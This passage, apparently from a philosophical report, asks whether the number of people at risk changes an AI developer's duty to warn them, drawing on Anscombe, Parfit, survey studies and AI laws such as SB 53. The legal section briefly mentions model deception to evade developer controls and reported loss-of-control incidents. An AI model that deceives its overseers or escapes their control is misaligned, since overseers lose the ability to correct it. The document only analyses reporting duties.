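### Anscombe's doctor

A decade before Taurek, Elizabeth Anscombe used the idea of wronging someone to question whether numbers count. Her two-page note *Who Is Wronged?* (1967) was a reply to Philippa Foot, who thought it obvious that the doctor in her drug case, which Taurek later borrowed, should save the five. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, quotes Anscombe's argument, which goes roughly like this:

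1. If the doctor gives the drug to nobody, she wrongs all six patients, because they needed it and she let it go to waste.
2. No patient can say that she owed the drug to him in particular. If one could say so, they all could, and she can't help them all.
3. So each patient's only claim is that the drug should go to him rather than be wasted.
4. If she gives it to the one who needs all of it, she hasn't wasted it, and she wrongs none of the other five.
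5. If she wrongs nobody, it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

Anscombe had no objection to a doctor who gives the drug to the five because there are more of them. Munoz-Dardé agrees that this is an intelligible reason, one the doctor may act on, but denies that it is a conclusive reason, one she must act on. In general, we don't have to act on a reason just because nothing counts against it. For example, someone who would like a peach but doesn't eat it isn't necessarily irrational. The comparison doesn't help much with the drug, though, because nobody dies as a result of not eating the peach.

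Scanlon answers Anscombe with the tie-breaker argument he took from Kamm, but Munoz-Dardé objects that only someone who already believes numbers matter would accept it.

A developer that keeps quiet to protect its lead is like a doctor who leaves the drug in the cupboard. People needed the warning, and nobody with a comparable need benefited from the silence. By Anscombe's own reasoning, the developer wrongs every one of them. Vera's case is different because the warning would delay her treatment, so silence would also meet a need. There, Anscombe's argument seems to permit either choice, which is still a bad result but better than requiring silence.

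But the second step of the argument doesn't fit a developer that made the danger. If the doctor had poisoned all six patients, she would owe each of them the antidote. She would still owe it to each of them if she didn't have enough for everyone, just as a bankrupt still owes all his creditors when he can't pay them all. So a developer that let billions die for Vera's sake could hardly claim that it had wronged nobody.

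Munoz-Dardé, whose slogan is "numbers don't count, people do," also considers the objection that it looks fanatical to let a rescuer save one person instead of a billion. She accepts that we can seriously doubt whether this is permissible, but finds it suspicious that the objector has to make the number so large. She thinks our reaction has more to do with how much one person can reasonably demand from limited resources. Suppose one teenager in a hundred million will die of a disease unless we redirect everything we now spend on education, the arts and the humanities to finding a cure. Few people would close all the schools, even though the teenager's need is as urgent as anyone's.

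This fair-share argument works well for public budgets, and it may also explain why Vera can't demand that the developer sacrifice everyone else's safety for her treatment. It works less well for Sanders's pilot, who must choose between a planet and one astronaut, because she isn't dividing a shared resource. Neither the astronaut nor the people on the planet would take more than a fair share of her rocket fuel. If she must still spare the planet, there must be another reason, most obviously the number of deaths.

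### Do wrongs add up?

Suppose a postal clerk secretly reads five hundred people's letters, reseals them perfectly, tells nobody and soon forgets what he read. None of the five hundred is worse off, so there are no harms to add up. He still seems to have done something worse than a clerk who read one person's letters, because he has wronged five hundred people. Someone could therefore believe that wrongs add up but deny that harms do.

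There is a good reason to treat a danger to everyone differently from a danger to one person, because one developer would have to answer for all eight billion deaths. This is true even though, as Taurek argued, nobody suffers the total harm. Similarly, the clerk wronged five hundred people and owes each of them an apology, so after making the first he still owes 499.

The five hundred letters suggest that the gravity of what someone has done doesn't depend on the largest single complaint against him. If it did, a sceptic could object that other victims don't make any one victim's complaint bigger, which is true. Ines can demand an apology for what the developer did to her, but Tom has to ask for his own, and nobody can complain of the total on her own behalf.

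A better objection is that endangering more people may not deserve more blame. Suppose two companies each hide a fatal fault to protect their profits, and neither knows how many customers have the faulty part. One turns out to have a single such customer and the other has forty. The executives were equally callous, and it isn't obvious that those at the second company deserve more blame for being unlucky, though many people would still say they did something worse. A developer that knowingly keeps quiet about a danger to everyone can't plead bad luck, because it knows how many people are at risk.

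However, anyone who adds up wrongs needs a restriction like the one in limited aggregation. If you fail to turn up for lunch with a friend, you wrong him slightly, and if slight wrongs simply added up, missing enough lunches would be as grave as murder. The restriction hardly matters when silence leads to eight billion deaths, since each of those wrongs is very serious. But it may matter in Case B, where probably nobody will die and each person can complain only of losing a one-in-two-million improvement in their chance of survival.

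On balance, silence towards billions seems a graver wrong than silence towards one person. As with the pharmacist, though, a graver breach needn't mean a more stringent duty. Silence wrongs Ines only if the developer has no good enough excuse. If the excuse is good enough for her and for each of the others, there are no wrongs to count. The number of wrongs therefore explains why we would condemn a developer so fiercely for keeping quiet out of greed, but it can't explain why the developer had to speak.

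### The last one per cent

So far, this report has treated a danger to everyone as a danger to a great many separate people, but it might also threaten something more. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's population and one that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greater difference in badness between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

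The death counts don't support him. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so the difference most people notice, between peace and the first war, is 99 times the difference between the two wars. The second war is special because it leaves no survivors to rebuild and have descendants. Rendall, who argues for an impersonal theory of population ethics, mentions an estimate that it would be "something like a million times worse" than the first. He also reports that in 2004 Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, "very conservatively". That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, which leaves very little for their descendants.

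In Case B, the warning reduces the risk by 1 in two million. Counting only people now alive, that is worth as much as preventing 4,000 deaths. If extinction were a million times as bad as the first war, the same reduction would be worth as much as preventing half the deaths in that war, or nearly four billion.

Parfit also addressed people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes in *‘Humanity’*, he argued that for them the greatest loss would be the achievements in the sciences and the arts, and the progress towards a just world, that future centuries would otherwise have brought.

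If they are right, the death of the last human being is not what matters most. In one of Finneron-Burns's cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. The species isn't extinct, but she doubts this would much comfort people who worry about extinction. In another, The Stupid Virus, people survive but lose the ability to reason, along with complex language, art and science. Parfit's second war is so much worse than the first only if the survivors of the first can rebuild.

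Caring about humanity's future also doesn't commit anyone to wanting as many people as possible. Sanders pointed out that water is valuable too, but you can drown in it. Similarly, Frick says that cherishing something for its own sake doesn't involve wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest than the Great Sphinx. Its members die, so preserving it means replacing them, although nobody can say how many trees make a forest. Even if we accept this, it shows only that there should be enough people to keep humanity going. Someone who cares about extinction for this reason can think it far worse than the first war without relying on a calculation of how many people will ever live.

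### Can people who never exist complain?

Finneron-Burns has also examined what would make extinction wrong from a contractualist standpoint. She considers four possible reasons: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them various psychological traumas. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

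The restriction follows from Scanlon's test, which considers what individuals could object to on their own behalf. A civilisation isn't an individual, and a person who is never conceived can't lose anything. It seems to follow that if everyone freely chose to have no children, and the last generation lived out their lives without distress, humanity would end without anyone being wronged. If a developer's system killed everybody, the killing would wrong eight billion people, but the end of humanity wouldn't be a further wrong to anyone. On this view, a danger to everyone differs from a danger to one person only in the number of people it threatens.

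The contractualist can recover some of what the view leaves out by considering the objections of people who are alive now. Someone who has spent thirty years breeding wheat for a drier climate can object, on her own behalf, that her work would lose its point if nobody were left to eat the wheat. In Case A, however, she would die along with everyone else, and her objection to being killed is surely much stronger.

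The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that people who never exist matter for their own sakes. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) examines his argument, which uses a case from Jonathan Glover. In this case, everyone alive can take a pill that makes them as well off as possible but infertile, so that they are the last generation. McMahan believes that taking the pill would make things worse. Since everyone who will ever exist if they take it is better off, he concludes that it must be worse because of the people who would otherwise have had good lives.

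Roberts accepts that possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, but she denies that this is enough for McMahan's conclusion. He also needs to show that when someone never exists, that person's loss counts against the outcome in which they don't exist. Roberts suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. She gives the example of a third child she could have had but didn't. Roberts thinks she was free not to have the child, even if the child would have been very happy and nobody else would have been worse off.

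McMahan replies that misery and happiness should be treated alike. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child who would have a miserable life. If that child's misery counts against creating it, a happy child's happiness should count in favour of creating it. Roberts answers that the miserable child suffers its loss in a world where it exists, whereas the happy child would suffer a loss only in a world where it never exists. Most of us think similarly about parents, who don't have to have children but must do their best for the ones they have.

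McMahan could complain that Roberts's rule just restates the view he is attacking. But he is the one trying to show that the missing people count, and the pill example won't persuade anyone who finds the rule plausible. A case of Parfit's may look more persuasive. A disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists have only enough antidote for France. Later generations are then all French, and their lives are very good but slightly worse than they would have been if other nations had survived. Parfit thought it absurd to call this future better because its average quality of life is higher. Roberts could call it worse without counting the billions of people missing from it, because most of those who became sterile have worse lives, and so do the later French, who can't import new foreign art or technology.

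Possible people may still have claims. Some philosophers argue that nothing in contractualism itself rules out a claim to exist. But Curran's argument suggests that each future person's claim would be weak, because we can do so little to change any one person's prospects. Counting future people wouldn't always favour a warning either. If the delay to Vera's treatment also led to the deaths of people who would have had children, those children would have claims against the warning.

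### One person on each of ten billion planets

The variant of the spaceship case that Taurek suggested to Sanders also separates the deaths from the loss of a civilisation. Each of ten billion planets has a civilisation like ours, and you must kill either one innocent person on Earth or one person on each of those planets. As many people die as when the ship hits the inhabited planet, but each planet loses only one person and its civilisation survives. Sanders thought this made for a sloppier story, but he acknowledged its advantage, since many people may feel that losing a civilisation, or a whole ecosystem, is a horror beyond the loss of a great many people.

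Glover's pill and Finneron-Burns's virus do the reverse, since they end a civilisation without killing anyone:

| Case | People killed | Does a civilisation end? | Does the population die out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship hits the planet | 10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| One person dies on each of ten billion planets | 10 billion | No | No |
| Everyone takes the infertility pill | None | Yes, eventually | Yes, eventually |
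| Everyone catches the virus | None | Yes | No |

Taurek would presumably toss a coin to decide whether to save the one person on Earth or the ten billion scattered across the planets. Most people would surely save the ten billion. If so, the number of deaths explains most of the influence "billions" has on whom we save, and Taurek can't attribute that influence to our horror at losing a civilisation. Yet the destruction of the whole planet does seem worse than the scattered deaths. The pill and the virus suggest why, because many people would find them appalling even though nobody dies. Experiments could help show how far we should trust such reactions.

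For the developer, the deaths and the end of civilisation are different kinds of reasons to warn. Every death would be a loss to somebody who can demand a warning. The end of civilisation would be a further reason, but nobody can demand a warning on that ground alone, just as nobody can claim the value that Sanders saw in there being people at all. Munoz-Dardé would ask how a reason that nobody can claim becomes a duty. That is a fair question when the reason is small, but it is very hard to believe that the developer may disregard the permanent end of all science and music.

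This further reason applies only when the risk is shared, because civilisation would survive the independent version of Case B. But on an ex post view, sharing the risk also makes each person's claim very weak. So a developer that considers only what it owes to individuals will find silence easiest to excuse when civilisation is at risk.

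## Do people's judgments about large numbers deserve trust?

Philosophers on both sides of this debate often appeal to what most people would say about a late train, a spaceship or a drug, but they seldom check whether they are right. Researchers have put similar questions to thousands of people, and some of the answers suggest that we are bad at judging large numbers. That would be a problem for anyone who uses such judgments to argue that small losses never outweigh a death, or that danger to billions makes the duty to warn overwhelming.

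### Death, paraplegia and a nail disease

Defenders of limited aggregation often say it fits common sense. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) tested this on a roughly representative UK sample of 389 people. Participants advised an imaginary health service that could pay for only one of two programmes. In the first question, one programme would cure people of a fatal autoimmune disorder and the other would cure people of a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. In the second, paraplegia replaced the nail disease.

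Participants first chose between curing 100 people of one condition and 100 of the other. Those who chose the fatal disorder then had to say how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding, or answer that no number would be large enough. When the other condition was the nail disease, 71% gave that answer, but only 13% did when it was paraplegia.

A third of the participants gave answers that fit limited aggregation. They said that enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh the deaths, but that no number of nail complaints would. Only 12% said that enough cases of either condition would outweigh the deaths, which is what adding up every loss requires. Another 12% always put the dying first.

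The remaining 44% fitted none of these views, mostly because they gave two groups of 100 equal priority even though one group faced something worse. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest some of them may agree with Taurek. He thought a bystander may save B's arm rather than C's life, so he could also accept saving 100 people from paraplegia rather than 100 from death. About a fifth of all participants gave these two groups equal priority while rating death as substantially worse, and another 6% put the people facing paraplegia first.

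Many respondents who gave both groups equal priority may have disliked choosing. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe American surveys by Damschroder and colleagues in which the share of people who gave a milder and a more severe condition equal priority ranged from 12% to 43%. The share was lowest when people were reminded that the other group would go untreated, and highest when they were asked which group would benefit more. A considered belief in Taurek's principle shouldn't depend so much on the wording.

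The answers about lesser ailments look steadier. In one of the American surveys, of more than 800 people, 40% would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than any number of people, up to a million, of paralysis in one foot. Only 7% made the same choice when the larger group had paraplegia. An older study of 42 students found a similar difference between a minor cyst and a tumour that causes debilitating headaches. Still, the British participants spent about six minutes on the survey and didn't discuss their answers with anyone. Limited aggregation was more popular than adding up every loss, but support from a third of the public is weak evidence that it is common sense.

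*Playing with Trolleys* also provides some evidence against Taurek, because its respondents rejected his claim that the number of victims is irrelevant. People in such surveys typically accept diverting a runaway trolley to save several people even though this kills one, but they don't accept pushing someone in front of it to save them. However, when respondents saw both problems together, many became less willing to divert the trolley. So their willingness to sacrifice one person for several depended partly on what else they had been asked to consider.

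The most relevant experiment for a developer whose warning would lead to job losses concerns the pandemic. In *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, Filippin and Mantovani (2025) asked people in Italy, the UK and the US to choose between outcomes with different numbers of deaths and lost jobs. Their choices depended mostly on the health outcomes. This fits the judgment that Tom's job matters less than Ines's safety, but it doesn't show that a death outweighs any number of lost jobs.

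### The same lives in a larger camp

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues examined whether people value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are in danger. They call this tendency psychophysical numbing because it resembles how one more candle is harder to notice in a bright room.

In one experiment, 162 students read about Rwandan refugees who would die without clean water. A small country could send a plane with equipment that would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day, whether it went to a camp of 11,000 people or one of 250,000. The researchers left out students who thought the plane would save more people in the smaller camp. The others rated the benefit of sending it at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they decided to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59%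 of the time.

Another 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% of them gave a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The 28% who gave the same number for every disease had a median answer of 100. But when the students could compare treatments side by side and see how many lives each would save, more than 60% ranked them by that number.

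Valuing the 1,500 refugees less because their camp is larger is a mistake on every view in this debate. Each of them loses as much in a large camp as in a small one, so someone who adds up losses gets the same total in either camp, and a numbers sceptic finds their claims equally strong.

People make this mistake less consistently than the original experiments suggested. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of them with 4,799 people in the US and the UK. They confirmed the result of the plane experiment twice, although the effect was much weaker the second time. The other experiment had compared the camps indirectly, by setting aid to each against spending on roads or jobs at home. The 54 students in the original had favoured the smaller camp, but people in all three replications favoured the larger one. These results should temper Slovic's (2024)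 claim, in *Valuing life*, that a life loses its value to us once a larger tragedy endangers many others too.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe a study of how large the death tolls of wars seem to people. The answers fitted a simple formula, where *k* is a constant:

*perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^0.32*

On this curve, a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. But when the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size was almost proportional to the number of deaths.

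In an article for the British Academy, Olivola argues that people are numb to large death tolls because they judge each toll against others they have come across, and small tolls are far more common than large ones. So they can easily tell five deaths from ten, but can barely tell five million from ten million. His model also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will seem more shocking in a country like the UK, which is unused to mass deaths. If he is right, how terrible a death toll feels depends partly on the news we are used to hearing, and that news is a poor guide to how terrible the toll is.

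### Four-fifths of humanity or everyone

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how most people compare near-extinction with extinction. They changed the death toll in the smaller catastrophe from Parfit's 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and everyone dying. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

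Some participants answered a changed version of the question. The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share of those with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version of the question | British | American | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
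|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| It kills people, and humanity has a wonderful future unless it dies out | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The low figures in the first row don't necessarily mean that people misjudged the numbers. Anyone who only counts deaths should judge the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying to be the greater one, as with Parfit's two wars. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the victims and neglected the long-term consequences. That would explain why more of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when people were made sterile instead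 of killed, though the result for sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample.

The reminder was only that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. Yet it roughly doubled both figures, so many of the original answers are unlikely to have been settled convictions. Half of the British participants who saw it still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. The last row is different because it changes the facts. Someone who cares about humanity's future has good reason to care more if that future will be wonderful.

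*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five more studies from the US and China. In the first American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for prevention to be society's very highest priority. In China, the medians were 15% and 40%. At least a third of the 185 Americans contradicted themselves, since 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, yet 71% named a required chance above their own estimate.

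The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in a study of 1,000 Americans. Half the participants first considered a danger to a city of one million people. This group set the required chance of extinction at a median of 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, but was no more willing to put resources into preventing extinction rather than into healthcare or education.

In another study, of 568 people, a short course in multiplying probabilities by what is at stake didn't change people's priorities either. Those who took the course even gave a lower median estimate of the risk, 5% instead of 12%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. That makes them weak evidence of how much people think is at stake. They also concern how society should divide its resources, whereas a warning doesn't have to take money from hospitals.

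### Numbers nobody can picture

The philosophers John Broome and Michael Huemer have argued that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers of people. Both were writing mainly about population ethics, but their argument also threatens the belief that no number of headaches could outweigh a death:

1. It seems to us that no number of headaches could outweigh a death.
2. To judge this by intuition, we would have to grasp how much pain billions of headaches involve, and nobody can. We imagine a large crowd, and it looks the same whether it stands for a million people or a billion.
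3. So it would seem to us that the headaches couldn't outweigh the death even if they did.
4. Its seeming so is therefore no evidence that it is so.

Huemer adds that we tend to overlook how small quantities mount up. Few people would guess how many years the minutes lost by the assistant's users add up to. Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes one reason for denying that headaches can outweigh a death.

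The British survey seems to offer a reply. If people simply couldn't handle large numbers, they should have refused to trade deaths for paraplegia as often as they refused to trade them for nail complaints. But numbing could produce this difference by itself. Suppose an ailment is a thousandth as bad as death. Someone who adds up losses correctly will say that a thousand cases are as bad as one death. If her sense of the total instead follows the curve for war deaths, the number of cases that seem as bad as one death is

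*n = 1,000^(1/0.32) ≈ 2.4 billion*

She might well call that "no number". For a condition half as bad as death, she would need only about nine cases. The curve for wars may not apply to ailments, but the survey can't rule this explanation out.

A better reply uses cases that involve few people. In Kamm's sore throat case, we can save one dying person, or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. Anyone who simply adds up losses must let the sore throat decide whom to save, and three people are easy to picture. Or suppose one patient has a migraine and twelve others have mild headaches, and we have medicine for either the one or the twelve. Many of us would treat the migraine, even though each patient would rather have one migraine than twelve mild headaches.

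Neither case shows that lesser harms could never add up to a greater one. Someone could explain the sore throat by fairness, since both dying people deserve an equal chance, and the migraine by giving extra weight to whoever would be worse off. Enough headaches would still outweigh that extra weight. The claim that no number would be enough covers numbers nobody can picture, so it has to rest on an argument, such as Steuwer's that citing headaches to a dying person would trivialise her death.

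### Can we trust the word "billions"?

If we can't picture billions of headaches, we can't picture billions of deaths either. Someone who feels that eight billion lives make the duty to warn overwhelming may be reacting to little more than the word "billion". Munoz-Dardé was suspicious when her critics needed a billion people to make their point, and the debunking argument partly supports her suspicion.

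A defender of the overwhelming-duty thesis can answer that numbing usually makes us underrate large numbers. If we extend the curve for wars to eight billion deaths, they seem only about 1,500 times as large as one death, so a duty that already feels overwhelming should be far stronger. But this argument assumes that the right response grows in proportion to the number of lives, which a numbers sceptic denies. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also assume this when they treat saving 200 lives as twice as valuable as saving 100. They state it as their own belief and don't test it in their experiments.

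Numbing might also explain why people find the levelling ceiling appealing, since it hardly rises between a thousand people and eight billion. But people can accept the ceiling without being numb to that difference. They can still want Hana to save the larger group when the risk to her is the same.

We can argue for counting lives by starting with five lives against one instead of billions, and asking why the reason for saving the five should stop applying to larger groups. This is a good argument against Taurek, but neither it nor an intuition about billions of lives shows how much a rescuer must sacrifice.

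A similar doubt applies to judgments about the tiny probabilities in Case B. Few of us can feel the difference between a 1 in 200,000 risk and a 1 in 2 million risk, which is a good reason to rely on everyday cases, as Curran does.

### What a survey can settle

We can't settle whether the numbers count by surveying people. If nine people in ten agreed with Taurek, Parfit's arguments against him would be as good as they are now. But we can use surveys to correct philosophers who claim that everyone shares their intuitions, and to find judgments that change when nothing relevant has changed. For example, people think saving the same 1,500 lives is less worthwhile when the camp is larger. We should give such judgments little weight. Judgments that stay the same are more promising, but they could still be prejudices that a whole population shares.

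Public bodies have another reason to care about popular support. Luptakova and Voorhoeve argue that a health authority's legitimacy depends partly on whether the public finds its principles reasonable, because the authority spends public money in the public's name. A developer deciding whether to warn everyone also has some reason to care about public support, since most of the people in danger never agreed to let it decide for them. But public support could make a decision more legitimate without making it right.

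Researchers could learn more about the developer's case by asking one group how much a company must be willing to lose to warn a single person, and asking other groups the same question about a thousand people and about eight billion. If the answers rose steeply, people would apparently think the duty becomes stricter as the numbers grow. If the answers levelled off, people might be numb to large numbers, or they might have a considered belief that there is a limit to what anyone can be asked to give up. We would still need a moral argument to decide whether they were right.

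## How do laws and company rules count the people in danger?

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to choose numbers without waiting for surveys like these. Some of their rules apply only when a system could harm dozens or thousands of people, while others apply as soon as one person is hurt. The number of people harmed or at risk can determine whether a duty applies and who must be told, and a cutoff can also trigger a shorter deadline or a higher penalty. A rule may use the number for only one of these purposes.

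### More than fifty people

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which covers developers of the most powerful AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, gives the law's definition of a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

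The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition as California's law. The match is weak evidence that fifty is the right number, because the governor reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law, and the compromise copied much of it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

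In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have duties that depend on this number. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their assessments whenever they release a new model. For risks from using a model internally, they must send the summary to a state office, normally every three months, and it stays confidential. In California, a developer also may not punish an employee who works on such risks for telling the state's attorney general that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who reported a danger to thirty people would have to rely on other laws for protection.

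Neither state requires the developer to tell the people in danger as soon as it learns of the danger. Suppose the system in Case A is still used only inside the company and has not yet harmed or deceived anyone. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is far above the threshold, but the developer could apparently comply with SB 53 by mentioning it in the next quarterly summary. Until then, the developer can stay silent about the risk as long as it doesn't make misleading statements about it.

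The words "single incident" can matter more than the threshold of fifty deaths. Suppose sixty people who have never met each use a model to make a nerve agent, and each kills one neighbour. The definition isn't met, because the sixty deaths happen in sixty incidents. It would be met if one of them had killed sixty people at a concert. Someone who adds up every loss would see no difference between the two cases. An ex post view would, if anything, give more weight to the scattered deaths, because when risks are independent it is nearly certain that somebody will die. Perhaps the legislators thought that the police and the courts could cope with sixty separate murders, but that reason has little to do with what the victims could demand.

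### When one person is enough

Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which can involve a single victim. A developer must report loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its parameters, if someone is killed or injured as a result. It must also report any harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises. Deception by a model to get round the developer's controls must be reported if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California allows fifteen days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe the incident happened.

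The number of victims affects a developer's duty to report only if the developer still controlled the model. A developer must report a model that escapes its control and breaks one person's wrist. If the model stays under control but helps a terrorist poison forty people, it is doubtful whether the developer must report it, because forty is below the threshold for a catastrophe.

Incidents in which nobody is hurt can be just as informative. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six of its safety incidents and began rolling out a new internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California later sued the company, and the attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Whichever law the suit relies on, SB 53 makes an incident reportable as loss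 of control only if it causes death or injury. Eighty incidents that hurt nobody would be reportable only if they qualified under SB 53's heading for deception.

Both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline is the same whether the incident endangers one person or a billion. If an incident killed five thousand people yesterday but threatens nobody today, California allows the full fifteen days. This makes sense if the report is meant to save people, since a faster report would not save anyone once the danger has passed.

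The definition of a serious incident in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes any incident that leads to even one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The code of practice that the EU published for these models in 2025 sets deadlines of ten days for a death, fifteen for serious harm to health, and two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The deadline for infrastructure may be shorter because a report could still help prevent deaths in a hospital without electricity, but comes too late for someone who has already died. This is a simpler explanation than that the code puts the lesser losses of many people ahead of one person's death.

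These reports all go to officials. An older duty, unrelated to AI, comes closest to the pharmacist's telephone call. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn her, call the police or do something else. A danger to one person is enough to override the patient's confidentiality.

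The same court soon refused to extend this duty to a larger group. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood because the threat had no identifiable victim, and it doubted that a general warning would have done much good.

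The decision makes some sense on ex ante views, which look at each child's prospects, because a threat spread over a neighbourhood leaves each child with a fairly small risk. But it has the same defect as saving Ted rather than eight hundred unknown New Yorkers, since the boy was no safer for being unknown. The reasoning also doesn't carry over to Case A, where either everyone dies or no one does, so every person is an identifiable potential victim.

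### Thousands of people, or another pandemic

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws such as SB 53. The framework covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an accident that seriously injured sixty people and killed nobody would meet the legal definition without reaching OpenAI's figure, although the framework gives that figure only as one example of what it covers.

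OpenAI's own policy on the gravest dangers, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher bar. It counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The original 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, referred only to "many individuals". OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that its other safeguards deal with many smaller harms. The threshold determines which risks the policy mainly covers, not when OpenAI should warn anyone. It may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

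Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets no general number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves SB 53's threshold to separate documents. Its passage on new chemical and biological weapons comes closest to a figure. The benchmark there is an event at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions of people, and the policy calls for stronger protections for a model that could help a well-resourced team build such weapons.

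Anthropic promises to inform the public about these risks by publishing Risk Reports, with some redactions. The reports are supposed to explain whether the company thinks its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. The policy also aims to ensure that, from the perspective of the world at large, the benefits exceed the costs. Taken literally, this is full aggregation. A slightly more convenient assistant, used by enough people, could then justify some deaths, just as enough late passengers could justify letting the train run over the man on the track. Anyone who would stop the train has to ask which benefits Anthropic may count.

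| Rule | Harm that triggers it | What the number does | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Starts duties to assess and disclose | The public at release; a state office for internal use |
| SB 53 and RAISE, loss of control | One person killed or injured | Starts a duty to report | A state office |
| SB 53 and RAISE, imminent danger | One person at risk of death or serious injury | Shortens the deadline to 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
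| EU code of practice | One person killed | Sets a ten-day deadline | The AI Office |
| *Tarasoff* | One identifiable victim threatened | Starts a duty to protect | Often the victim or the police |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Selects the risks the policy focuses on | Nobody in particular |
| Anthropic's policy on new weapons | An event like COVID-19 or worse | Calls for stronger protections | The public, through Risk Reports |

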